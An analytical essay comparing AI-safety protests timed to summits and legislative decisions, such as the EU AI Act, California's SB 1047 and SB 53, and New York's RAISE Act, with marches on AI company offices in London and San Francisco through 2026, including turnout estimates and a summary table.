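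Companies lobbied the negotiators mostly in private meetings. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry, and that Pichai met three commissioners in a single day. The European start-ups Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha lobbied the French and German governments. France, Germany and Italy then proposed regulating the uses of AI instead of the underlying models. Under their plan, developers would publish information about safety tests but would not at first face penalties for withholding it. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* reports that companies including Apple, Google and SAP signed a letter supporting the plan, and that one MEP called it "a declaration of war".

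Advocates of binding rules got unexpected help in November, when OpenAI's board suddenly dismissed Altman. *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*, a Reuters report published by Fortune, described how lawmakers and experts cited the dismissal in the debate. Its headline quoted the argument that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders".

The December agreement kept binding duties for the most capable models. Parliament secured some regulation of frontier AI without any known demonstration in support of it, which suggests that lawmakers do not always need public protests to act. But a duty to test models costs companies far less than a pause would, so lawmakers might still need public pressure before they supported a pause. Protesters could have changed little by the final vote in March 2024, when MEPs approved the law by 523 votes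 to 46.

### The amendment of 2026

After the law took effect, the most prominent campaign for a pause in Brussels sought to delay the law itself. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that in June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if technical standards and guidelines were not ready. Cooley's *European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act* (2025) noted that the chief executives of major European companies published an open letter the following month asking von der Leyen for a two-year pause.

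In November the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. Most of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *‘Pure Regulatory Chaos’* (2025) reported that companies were freezing their compliance work because they did not know whether the changes would pass in time. The amendment took effect six days before the deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

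Some opponents of the delay spoke inside Parliament. On 9 June 2026, Liam Whitton of Humanists UK told a seminar there that the delay, AI companion apps and weaker duties on AI literacy could together harm public health, according to Humanists International's *Humanists call on European Parliament to protect human-centric care in AI rules* (2026). His invitation came through a formal dialogue between the EU institutions and religious and philosophical organisations.

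PauseAI's second Brussels demonstration took place while the amendment was pending, but its published demands mentioned neither the amendment nor the delay.

### Inside and outside Parliament, 23 February 2026

The demonstration concluded PauseCon Brussels, the second of PauseAI's training conferences. According to Miller, the Brussels conference was started and funded by Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who had attended the first in London. PauseAI's original invitation, *PauseCon Brussels 2025*, promised the group's "biggest ever protest" at the end. The organisers chose the eventual date partly to suit the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They tied the protest to the institution and to their own conference, but not to any vote.

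The organisers counted about 80 participants from fifteen countries. After two days of training, the group held a conference inside the European Parliament on Monday morning, hosted by Ondřej Kolář, a Czech MEP. The organisers say eight of Parliament's 720 members attended, along with some aides and journalists. Russell told them that the world was on a path towards losing control of AI. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, asked MEPs to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. He called the AI Act important but said it was not designed for the existential risk from the race to build such systems.

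Fournes also had to explain what Europe could achieve without the United States. At the New Delhi summit the week before, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said the US government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* records Fournes's answer that countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance. The comparison is weak, because the United States helped negotiate that agreement, and a pause without American companies would leave out most of the leading developers. Fournes argued more concretely that European governments could restrict the supply of chipmaking machines, because ASML, which makes them, is Dutch and depends on optics from Zeiss in Germany.

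The MEPs were more willing to discuss the danger than to endorse a pause. Kolář said something terrible might happen if lawmakers did not regulate the pace of development. Brando Benifei, an Italian who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, called loss of control a real threat. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, went furthest, saying that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium on AI development". She also proposed working with the companies' chief executives on a framework, because they were also warning of the danger.

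In the afternoon about 100 people demonstrated on the Place du Luxembourg, two minutes' walk from Parliament's entrance. They had police permission for one hour. The centrepiece was to be a large black box representing the opacity of frontier AI. PauseAI called on the EU to start negotiating a treaty that would pause systems beyond the current state of the art until safety research had made demonstrable progress. It also asked for international oversight of computing power, mandatory safety evaluations and democratic control over AI.

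Parliament could not have granted the protesters' main request. Under the EU's treaties, the member governments authorise negotiations on an international agreement, normally on the Commission's recommendation, and Parliament votes on the result. MEPs could have passed a resolution in favour of talks, but the protesters did not ask for one. Parliament did have a vote on the pending amendment.

PauseAI's figure of 100 is weak evidence of support in Brussels, because if most of the 80 conference participants stayed for the demonstration, only a few dozen other people can have joined them. Press coverage also seems to have been limited. The organisers say the conference led to press coverage but do not name an outlet, and no independent report of the demonstration has surfaced.

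A smaller protest in the same city did get coverage a month later. On 25 March about 20 people gathered outside a hotel hosting a data-centre forum, and the Brussels broadcaster BX1 covered them in *L'IA bousille tout*. They wanted a moratorium on building data centres, mainly because of the environmental impact. Their spokesperson said a centre planned for the north of the city would use as much energy as 115,000 residents. In 2023, a protest by five people outside Microsoft had also attracted a reporter. Both small protests took place at an industry event and gave journalists a local or topical story, which the larger crowd outside Parliament may have lacked. PauseAI's own march in London five days later drew more people and much more coverage.

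### What Bricmont asked for

PauseAI's leaders later said that Bricmont had agreed with them at the conference but had asked for more public support. In another version, they say that an unnamed MEP agreed but "could not act" without public support. This second claim is stronger because it implies that the MEP was waiting for voters to move first, whereas a politician who asks for more support may already be doing what she can.

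Both versions come from the organisers, who told the story while asking for money to build such support. The account of the conference they wrote that week quotes Bricmont on the moratorium but does not include the request. She may well have made it, since a sympathetic politician would naturally say such a thing to campaigners, though it is also a polite way to avoid promising anything.

She made the remark at the conference, before anyone gathered on the square, so it is not evidence that the demonstration influenced her, even if the organisers reported her words exactly. She heard PauseAI's case because she came to a meeting that featured a well-known scientist and had a fellow MEP as host. Her remark is better evidence that meeting lawmakers and arguing the case can win their agreement without leading them to act.

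It does give some support to PauseAI's view that politicians need to know their voters care. But Bricmont's voters are in Belgium, and a crowd of mostly volunteers from fifteen countries could show her little about what those voters think. Letters from her constituents, or a regular Belgian group that asked to meet her, would answer her request more directly. To find out whether public support changes what she does, PauseAI would have to show her that support and then see whether she proposed a resolution or an amendment.

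The conference brought volunteers to Brussels and gave them a reason to stay until Monday, and the demonstration gave them a public role after a morning in which politicians and experts did most of the talking. But holding the demonstration after the conference limited the pressure it could put on MEPs, who heard the case for a pause before they could see how many people had come to support it. PauseAI does not say in its account whether any MEPs joined the crowd afterwards.

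### After the conference

Within weeks, participants had founded PauseAI Belgium and started a project in which volunteer lawyers are exploring lawsuits over governments' failure to address AI risk, according to the group's leaders. Miller says several participants have also met their own MEPs, but he does not name the MEPs or say what they agreed to do. These meetings are closer to what Bricmont reportedly wanted than the demonstration was, because an MEP can see that the person asking is a voter from her own country.

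Benifei offered the most specific policy idea, which concerned the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Miller writes that Benifei thought the code could also cover "internal deployment", meaning a company's in-house use of a model before public release. PauseAI's leaders describe a more ambitious proposal, in which the code would move towards restricting development once models passed certain capability thresholds. Their version is much closer to a pause, and Benifei may have suggested both. The group's own report of the day quotes neither proposal.

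Benifei could not make either change himself, because the Commission oversees the code and Parliament does not vote on it. In June 2026, Miller still only hoped that PauseAI could work with Benifei on the idea. The amendment that took effect in July left the development of frontier models unrestricted.

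## State bills and Congress in the United States

American campaigners have had more binding decisions to try to influence than European campaigners. In 2024 and 2025, two governors and the US Senate decided the fate of important AI legislation, and who decided and how was public record. AI safety groups took part mostly through letters, phone calls and meetings. There is no clear record of them holding a street demonstration for any of the state bills, though small rallies often go unrecorded. For example, PauseAI's own list of milestones omits its London protest of November 2024.

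On 20 October 2026, students and activists walked out in about 50 places to demand that Congress freeze AI development. A new organisation called Irreplaceable planned the walkouts, and many of its partners were better known for campaigning on climate, labour or women's rights than on AI.

### A veto and a signature in California

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans for these models and be able to shut them down, and the state could have sued if a model caused a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

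Governor Newsom's decision on the bill suited a timed protest better than any summit did, because protesters had about a month before his deadline and needed to persuade only one person, who had not committed himself. Supporters used the month to collect signatures from people he might listen to. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed one letter, and more than 100 people from the film industry signed another. Three organisations had co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped draft and promote it: Economic Security Project Action; the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit; and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

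The opponents who wrote to Newsom had more power over his political future than the supporters who did. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. On 17 September, Newsom told a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried about a "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers.

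Newsom's veto message gave different reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He thought it could give the public "a false sense of security". A crowd in Sacramento could hardly have answered these objections to the bill's design. But the message may have left out the reasons that mattered most to him. If he was mainly worried about the industry and his party, a large crowd might have shown him that a veto could also hurt him politically.

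Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's requirement to build in a shutdown mechanism and its special liability for catastrophes. Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice after the veto, and he said SB 53 responded to their recommendations and balanced safety with growth.

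The two bills make a useful comparison because they had the same author and went to the same governor. Street protest does not easily explain why one failed and the other passed, since no large demonstration stands out in either year. SB 53's weaker requirements and Anthropic's endorsement before the final vote explain it better. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI was on hunger strike in San Francisco while the bill awaited Newsom's signature, but he sat outside Anthropic's office and directed his protest at the company.

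Encode also co-sponsored SB 53. A few of its people worked on the bill's text, and their work drew a sharper response from OpenAI than most protests had. OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as part of the company's court case against Elon Musk. Calvin said OpenAI was trying to intimidate critics of its position on SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind Encode.

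### New York's six-month wait

New York's RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million.

A protest would have been hard to time to Governor Hochul's signature, because a New York governor's deadline starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, which can be months after the vote. Meanwhile, negotiations over the amendments continued, mostly out of public view. Supporters again relied on letters. In December, more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes. She signed it, but with changes. She said the law built on California's framework and set a common standard while the federal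 government lagged behind. California had already passed its law, and companies would have to obey it from 1 January 2026 whatever New York did.

The technology industry had also begun to pressure legislators with campaign spending that protesters could not match. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports AI companies, made Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, its first target when he ran for Congress. By August 2026, Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, was reporting that the fund was projected to spend $200 million on the midterm elections. Legislators deciding whether to support an AI bill have to weigh voters' anger against spending on that scale.

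Companies also promoted bills of their own. In Illinois, OpenAI backed SB 3444, a 2026 bill to shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Common Dreams listed this kind of legal immunity among the company's lobbying aims, even when someone used AI to create a chemical or nuclear weapon. Safety groups need a bill like this to fail rather than pass, which is hard to plan a protest around because most bills die in committee without a vote.

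### Ninety-nine senators

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The ban would have kept states, including California and New York, whose bills were still pending, from regulating AI for years.

Shu names PauseAI and Encode among the groups that ran phone banks (volunteers calling voters or lawmakers' offices) against the ban. She judged the campaign to be mostly a higher-level policy push rather than a grassroots effort. That fits the other opposition that June, which came from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, whom senators could not dismiss as outsiders.

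The ban came closer to surviving than the lopsided vote suggests. The House had passed the bill, including the ban, by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the ban was in it. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's chief supporter, to shorten it to five years, but she withdrew the day before the vote. After that the ban had little chance, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

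Blackburn said the compromise would still let technology companies exploit children, performers and conservatives. Her state is home to Nashville's music industry and had passed a law the year before to protect singers from AI copies of their voices. Pressure from constituents who stood to lose that law therefore best explains her change of mind. Phone calls from AI safety volunteers may have added to the pressure, but she did not mention their concern, human extinction, among her reasons.

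On 7 July, three days after Trump signed the budget bill, members of the Bay Area branch of Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, demonstrated outside Sam Altman's house because he had supported the bill. According to Shu, AI's energy use and its effect on jobs were minor themes of the protest.

### Why a vote is a different target from a summit

Legislative votes are a more valuable target for protesters than summit declarations because, unlike declarations, they can create legal duties. They are also harder to influence because companies have more to lose and spend more to protect their interests, whereas no technology company needed a $200 million fund to weaken the Paris declaration.

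Legislative dates are harder to plan protests around than summits because they move. Governments announce summits months ahead, which is how PauseAI could arrange protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit. Hochul signed half a year after the legislature voted, and the Senate removed the ban before dawn, during an all-night session. Organisers could not have promised volunteers a useful time and place to protest for either event. California's deadline for signing bills is more predictable, so it was probably the best opportunity that AI safety groups passed up.

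Politicians are easier to hold accountable for a legislative vote than for a summit text. Nobody outside the negotiations knows which official struck a phrase from a summit text, but the record of a Senate vote names every member, and each of them answers to voters in one state. PauseAI's theory that politicians act when they see that their own voters care therefore fits legislative votes much better than it fits the Bletchley Park summit. The theory also suggests that phoning a politician's office may do more than holding a placard, because the person answering can ask where the caller lives. *reflections on pausecon 2026*, a participant's account of a PauseAI training conference, describes activists who made signs, trained to lobby, held meetings and protested. Local organisers there described following up repeatedly with their representatives.

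Newsom was a partial exception. He could not run for a third term as governor, so Californian voters had less influence over him than over a legislator facing re-election.

### OpenAI's lobbying office, August 2026

Some activists confronted the people who lobby Congress. Common Dreams reported that on 10 August 2026, more than 30 students went to OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, a few blocks from the White House. They occupied the front lobby for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them, by Sunrise's count. One sign read "OpenAI Bought My Senator".

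The students had just attended a training event run by Sunrise, the Young Democratic Socialists of America and a group called QuitGPT. They talked about jobs, drinking water and money in politics, and did not demand a pause in frontier AI development. Their choice of place made sense because OpenAI was lobbying for another federal ban on state AI laws, with Trump's support. The Senate's 99 votes a year earlier had evidently not settled the matter. A legislative victory also differs from a signed treaty in that opponents can try again in the next bill.

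Congress was in its August recess, so the protesters could not have affected a vote that week. Sunrise and its allies, by contrast, used the recess to hold actions in more than 20 states, calling on elected officials to "Dump Big Tech". Members of Congress spend much of a recess at home, where constituents can reach them more easily than in Washington, so it can be a good time to protest outside the capital.

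### Who called the October walkout

Irreplaceable launched at the end of August 2026, less than eight weeks before the walkout. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the group's founders as climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national labour unions. The group sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". It wants ordinary Americans to decide how AI is used and share in its economic benefits, and it wants to prevent the development of systems that could threaten humanity.

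Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* at first listed 18 partners, including Stop The AI Race, Women's March, Sunrise, the union National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen. Irreplaceable later added four more, including Campus Climate Network. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US appeared on the list.

The breadth of this coalition was new. PauseAI had spent three years building a movement around one fear and had trouble attracting people who did not already share it. Irreplaceable started with organisations that had members, mailing lists and experience of mass protest, then offered them a demand that could accommodate their own concerns. The risk was that each partner would interpret "freeze" differently.

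Critics questioned how spontaneous the movement was. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* that Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses each. Jeremy Ornstein, one of Irreplaceable's strategists, also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047 two years earlier. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had said that Irreplaceable originated at the center. Protos linked the campaign to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors pay for much of the work on AI risk, and quoted a sceptic who called it astroturf, meaning a fake grassroots movement.

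Protos is plainly hostile, and some of its criticisms are stronger than others. Unions and environmental groups also pay organisers, and paying a recruiter does not make the students who turned up insincere. Irreplaceable's silence about its donors is harder to defend, because it calls itself "people-powered" and accuses technology companies of buying influence. The money does not seem to have drawn large crowds. Protos reported a target of more than 100 colleges, about twice the number of places that took part.

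### A slogan from 1982

The word "freeze" came from the campaign against nuclear weapons. According to the walkout page, a million people filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982, after which "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The page also described people as having "walked out" that day, although it was a Saturday.

In *Freeze AI!*, an essay in The Nation, Lovely (2026) traces the nuclear freeze movement to a four-page proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, for the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1980, before the Central Park rally, activists put a freeze proposal on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts, and 59% of voters approved it in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later ballots, most of them in November 1982, a few months after the rally, covered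 about a third of the American electorate. Politicians could therefore judge how their own voters felt from election results as well as from the rally.

Forsberg's proposal was also easier for a government to act on because Forsberg specified which activities would stop and which two countries would stop them. Irreplaceable wanted a freeze until the public had more say over AI, a share in its benefits and stronger protection from catastrophe, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. Reasonable people could disagree for decades about whether Congress had met those conditions. A freeze that binds only American companies would also face PauseAI's objection to any country stopping alone. Forsberg had avoided that objection by including the Soviet Union.

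### Fifty places, two head counts

Nearly all the coverage used the number 50, but outlets applied it to different things. KQED reported 50 cities and college campuses, and WTXL reported more than 50 locations. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, relaying a France 24 report, gave more than 50 cities. "Locations" is the safest reading, because some events were close together. In Colorado, Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* described students who protested at the School of Mines in Golden and then joined the rally in downtown Denver, so a national total that added up attendance at every event would count them twice.

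KQED counted about two dozen people at the San Francisco event, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported "dozens" at Purchase College, north of New York City. Fifty events the size of San Francisco's would have drawn about 1,200 people. Boston's turnout may have been much larger than San Francisco's, since Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) named seven universities that organisers expected to take part. The station gave no attendance figure afterwards.

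Holding the event on a Tuesday probably raised turnout on campuses, where a walkout only makes sense on a day with classes, and lowered it elsewhere. La Nación reported about 150 people at the rally at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on Saturday 14 November, roughly six times KQED's count for 20 October.

Local television covered the walkout widely, considering its size. Each station could send a reporter to a nearby campus and interview a student with a local complaint. At Florida A&M University, the complaint was AI-powered surveillance. In Golden, the organiser talked about classmates using AI to cheat, and about the climate and jobs for programmers. At Purchase, one student said that people "aren't able to read or write anymore". Holding many small protests on one day had also helped PauseAI before the Seoul summit, but that led to one story in TIME, while Irreplaceable got many local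 ones.

Most reports included the demand for a freeze, though not always accurately. In Washington, Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* opened with a different demand from the one Irreplaceable had made, and described the freeze on AI itself only further down. The confusion is understandable, since protesters in several cities did object to data centres. But a legislator could support a halt to building data centres in one state while rejecting a national halt to developing AI.

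UA.News also cited a finding that 71% of Americans expect AI to cause job losses. That gave reason to expect sympathy for the protesters, but it did not measure support for a freeze.

### Aimed at lawmakers, outside a company

The San Francisco rally took place outside OpenAI's headquarters, although its national demand was for Congress to act. One placard read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". Activists in the city regularly protested there, with marches on AI companies in March, July and September 2026. An organiser from Stop The AI Race spoke at the rally. In July 2025, Stop AI had similarly advertised a San Francisco protest under the slogan "Close OpenAI!" while addressing its demand to the US government.

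Protesting at OpenAI's offices gives reporters a recognisable backdrop, and the offices are open on weekdays, but OpenAI cannot pass laws and its employees are a small part of any politician's electorate. A crowd at a representative's district office could have asked for a meeting and a public answer, as volunteer lobbyists for some AI safety groups do.

Organisers in other cities did choose public buildings, but not federal ones. In Boston, demonstrators gathered at the Massachusetts State House, where the president of the state teachers' union demanded "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). In Denver, they met outside the Public Utilities Commission. The organiser, John Henry Williams, wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres, and called on the governor, the mayor and the city council to act. These officials could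 meet some of the protesters' demands without Congress, so the change of target may have been sensible, but it also reduced the pressure on Congress.

### Congress before the midterms

In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill that the protesters could support, which would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. It was close to what AI safety groups had wanted since 2023, and far closer than anything a summit had produced. The walkout page linked to Sanders's announcement as the source of a quotation, but the local television reports did not mention the bill. In June, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* had reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer was preparing a milder bill to make testing of frontier models mandatory.

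No vote on a freeze appears to have been scheduled for that week. Members of Congress usually leave Washington to campaign in the weeks before an election. Republicans also controlled both chambers, so Sanders and Casar could not bring their bill to a vote on their own. The walkout, two weeks before the 3 November elections, was timed to the midterm campaign rather than to a decision about AI.

That could still have been useful, because candidates want votes most in the last two weeks of a campaign. But the local reports do not describe protesters asking named candidates to support the Sanders–Casar bill. On the day of the walkout, News 12 covered the close Hudson Valley House race between Mike Lawler and his challenger, Cait Conley, but its report on the students did not include either candidate's view of a freeze. Asking both candidates about it would have turned a general demand into one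 that voters could use on 3 November.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* may explain why the organisers did not press harder. It sets aside 2026 for building a base of supporters and 2027 for forming a coalition with a shared federal agenda. The group wants to make AI an unavoidable issue in the 2028 elections, push a new president and Congress to legislate in 2029, and have binding rules in place by 1 January 2030. On this timetable, the walkout was mainly a way to recruit, despite the slogan "Freeze AI Now". The number of people who joined a campus group afterwards would be a better measure of the walkout's success than a vote in Congress, but Irreplaceable does not seem to have published that figure.

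The plan is slow given the danger it describes. The walkout page quoted an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that companies must slow down. Someone who takes those statements literally has a reason to want legislation before 2029. A campaigner could answer that building support takes years, and that a new group's demand will not speed up a Congress unwilling to pass a freeze in 2026.

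No member of Congress is reported to have responded to the walkout. In September, more than a month before it, Sanders called it irresponsible to let the companies make their products more advanced, and Senator Chris Murphy described the companies as being in a "blind race". Irreplaceable used both statements to promote the walkout. There would be better evidence of the walkout's influence if the Sanders–Casar bill gained a co-sponsor who said that students in their district had raised the issue.

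## Marches on AI company offices, and how timed protests compare

About 300 people marched past AI company offices in London in February 2026, fifteen times as many as had protested in Parliament Square before the Paris summit a year earlier. San Francisco had similar marches in March and July. None of these marches was timed to a summit or vote, but they also took place later, mostly on Saturdays, and with more organisations behind them. These differences account for most of the gap in turnout, so it is only weak evidence that marches on company offices attract more people than protests timed to government events.

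### King's Cross, 28 February

The London march began at OpenAI's office and stopped at Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. The offices are all near King's Cross station, so the crowd could walk between them and hear speeches at each.

Estimates of the crowd vary widely. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak, and Pull the Plug estimated 500 over the whole day. Evans's Spectator column, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026), put 100 at the opening rally. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". Evans may have counted before latecomers arrived, but no other report comes near the volunteer's figure.

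The marchers wanted the chief executives of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would in principle, so the request was aimed mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic. PauseAI called such statements a first step towards binding international regulation. It also complained that the British government had passed no new AI safety law and had not even held a consultation on one.

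Miller lists coverage in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal. TIME quoted protesters before both the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but no summit protest is known to have been covered by three outlets of that size.

Many marchers came over issues other than a pause. Transformer found that data centres and their water use were among the most common complaints. A musician suggested licensing AI only for legitimate uses, and a group of picture-book authors and illustrators objected to companies copying their work. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke outside one of the offices about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. A journalist could therefore have described the march accurately without focusing on extinction.

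### San Francisco in March, July and September

Stop The AI Race asked the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly did the same. For the March event, Stop The AI Race (2026) proposed that independent auditors check compliance. An executive could make this promise without having to pause right away, which makes the demand easier to accept but limits what the promise would achieve. Someone would still have to decide which companies count as major and what makes a rival's promise credible.

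On Saturday 21 March the group marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's company xAI. Campbell (2026) reported "dozens" of protesters in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, for the television station ABC7. Michaël Trazzi, the organiser, claimed nearly 200. According to Futurism, he also called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. That is plausible even on a lower count, because the earlier protests with known turnout were small. ABC7's headline paired the march with a White House push for a national AI framework. An office protest can evidently benefit from political news even when the organisers did not time it to that news.

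The next march, on Saturday 11 July, went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, a report for the local site Mission Local, described "hundreds" of people. Other outlets were more specific but disagreed:

- Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle.
- rf-news' *San Francisco*, a German report, gave about 350.
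- Financial Express (2026) gave about 400.

None of these reports explains how anyone counted the marchers, so the range of 200 to 400 is safer to cite than any one figure. rf-news lists six groups in the coalition, including PauseAI, Stop AI and QuitGPT. Police closed streets for the march and there were no confrontations, although earlier protests at OpenAI had ended in arrests.

The September march was much smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people for the local station KTVU. The march started at 9 am on a Thursday, the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference that drew some 43,000 people to the city. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the conference. The protesters walked from OpenAI to Anthropic's office, next to the conference, and then to City Hall. There they asked the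 mayor, Daniel Lurie, and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*.

Trazzi, in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, called the march "rapid-response". In the previous week, Amodei and Altman had both argued for government intervention in the pace of AI development. The federal government had not responded, so Trazzi wanted the city to enforce a pause within its limits. Even if the city had the legal power to do this, companies could continue training in data centres elsewhere. Nobody was making a public decision at Dreamforce, a company event, so the march was still an office protest, though it ended at a government building.

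### Downing Street in September and November

PauseAI UK aimed its next protests at the prime minister, and on Tuesday 15 September supporters stood at the gates of Downing Street. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands of people had joined the campaign in recent days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction. Foot did not say how many people attended the protest. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) also covered the protest and linked it to an Anthropic researcher's warning.

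On the same day, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress in Brighton that the government should "heed the warnings" of those at the forefront of developing AI. Her speech is therefore better evidence that the government was listening to people in the industry than that it was listening to protesters.

The larger London march, on Saturday 21 November, went from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). It was therefore aimed at the government and is included here only for comparison with the office marches. The reports connect it to recent AI incidents but not to any vote or summit, so it does not appear to have been a timed protest either.

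A News reported "hundreds" of marchers. A correspondent for the Russian state agency TASS, quoted in Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, put the crowd at about 1,000. If that estimate is right, the British chapter drew about three times as many people to a government target as it had to company offices nine months earlier.

Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged world leaders to agree on global AI safeguards and looked ahead to the 2027 G20 summit in Manchester, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). He was continuing an existing policy, since Haigh had said in September that the government was ready to work with international partners on AI safety, though the march may have encouraged Burnham.

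### Why march on a company?

Company executives can make the promise that Stop The AI Race wants without waiting for a treaty or a law. The organisers of the July march also argued that public scrutiny could push companies to behave more responsibly, according to Hindustan Times. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who took part, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations might not be enough by themselves but could lead people to contact their elected representatives. In her view, a march on OpenAI affects policy partly through the same politicians that a summit protest tries to reach.

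Before Bletchley, campaigners blamed weak AI laws on the companies' access to politicians. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a call to join the October 2023 protests, argued that politicians mostly met AI company executives and would therefore favour measures in the companies' interest. This is a reason to put competing pressure on politicians, but it could equally justify protesting against the companies that lobby them.

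Employees were another audience. In September the organisers asked staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to join the march, and protesters called on them to leave their jobs. The larger marches were all on Saturdays, when few people are in the office, so they probably reached more passers-by than employees at their desks. Financial Express reports that some people who worked in AI joined the July march, but no report describes anyone resigning because of a march.

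Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had responded directly to the demand by July. In September both chief executives spoke in favour of slowing the pace, which was closer to what the marchers wanted than anything either had said in the spring. The marches could have contributed, but the companies had also had serious security incidents over the summer, and their own researchers were issuing public warnings. Hassabis had endorsed a pause in principle in January, before any of the 2026 marches.

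### All the cases together

In the table, "timed" marks protests that organisers tied to a summit, an international meeting or an election campaign.

| Date and place | Target | Turnout and source | Main outlets | Official response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023, Brussels | Microsoft | Volpicelli: 5 | Politico | No known reply | No pause |
| 21 Oct 2023, several countries | Governments before Bletchley (timed) | An attendee: 30 to 40 in San Francisco | Westminster Extra | Clifford had already rejected a pause | Declaration without limits on training |
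| 1 Nov 2023, Bletchley Park | Summit delegates (timed) | Perrigo: "a small coterie" | TIME, Islington Tribune | No known reply | The same declaration |
| 12 Feb 2024, San Francisco | OpenAI | No count | Bloomberg, VentureBeat | No known reply | No known change |
| 13 May 2024, thirteen countries | Ministers before Seoul, and OpenAI (timed) | Gordon: about 20 in London; KQED: about a dozen in San Francisco | TIME, KQED | OpenAI did not answer KQED | Company pledges, no treaty talks |
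| 21 Nov 2024, London | Meeting of AI safety institutes (timed) | Miller: under 50 | None known | No known reply | Joint mission statement, no treaty |
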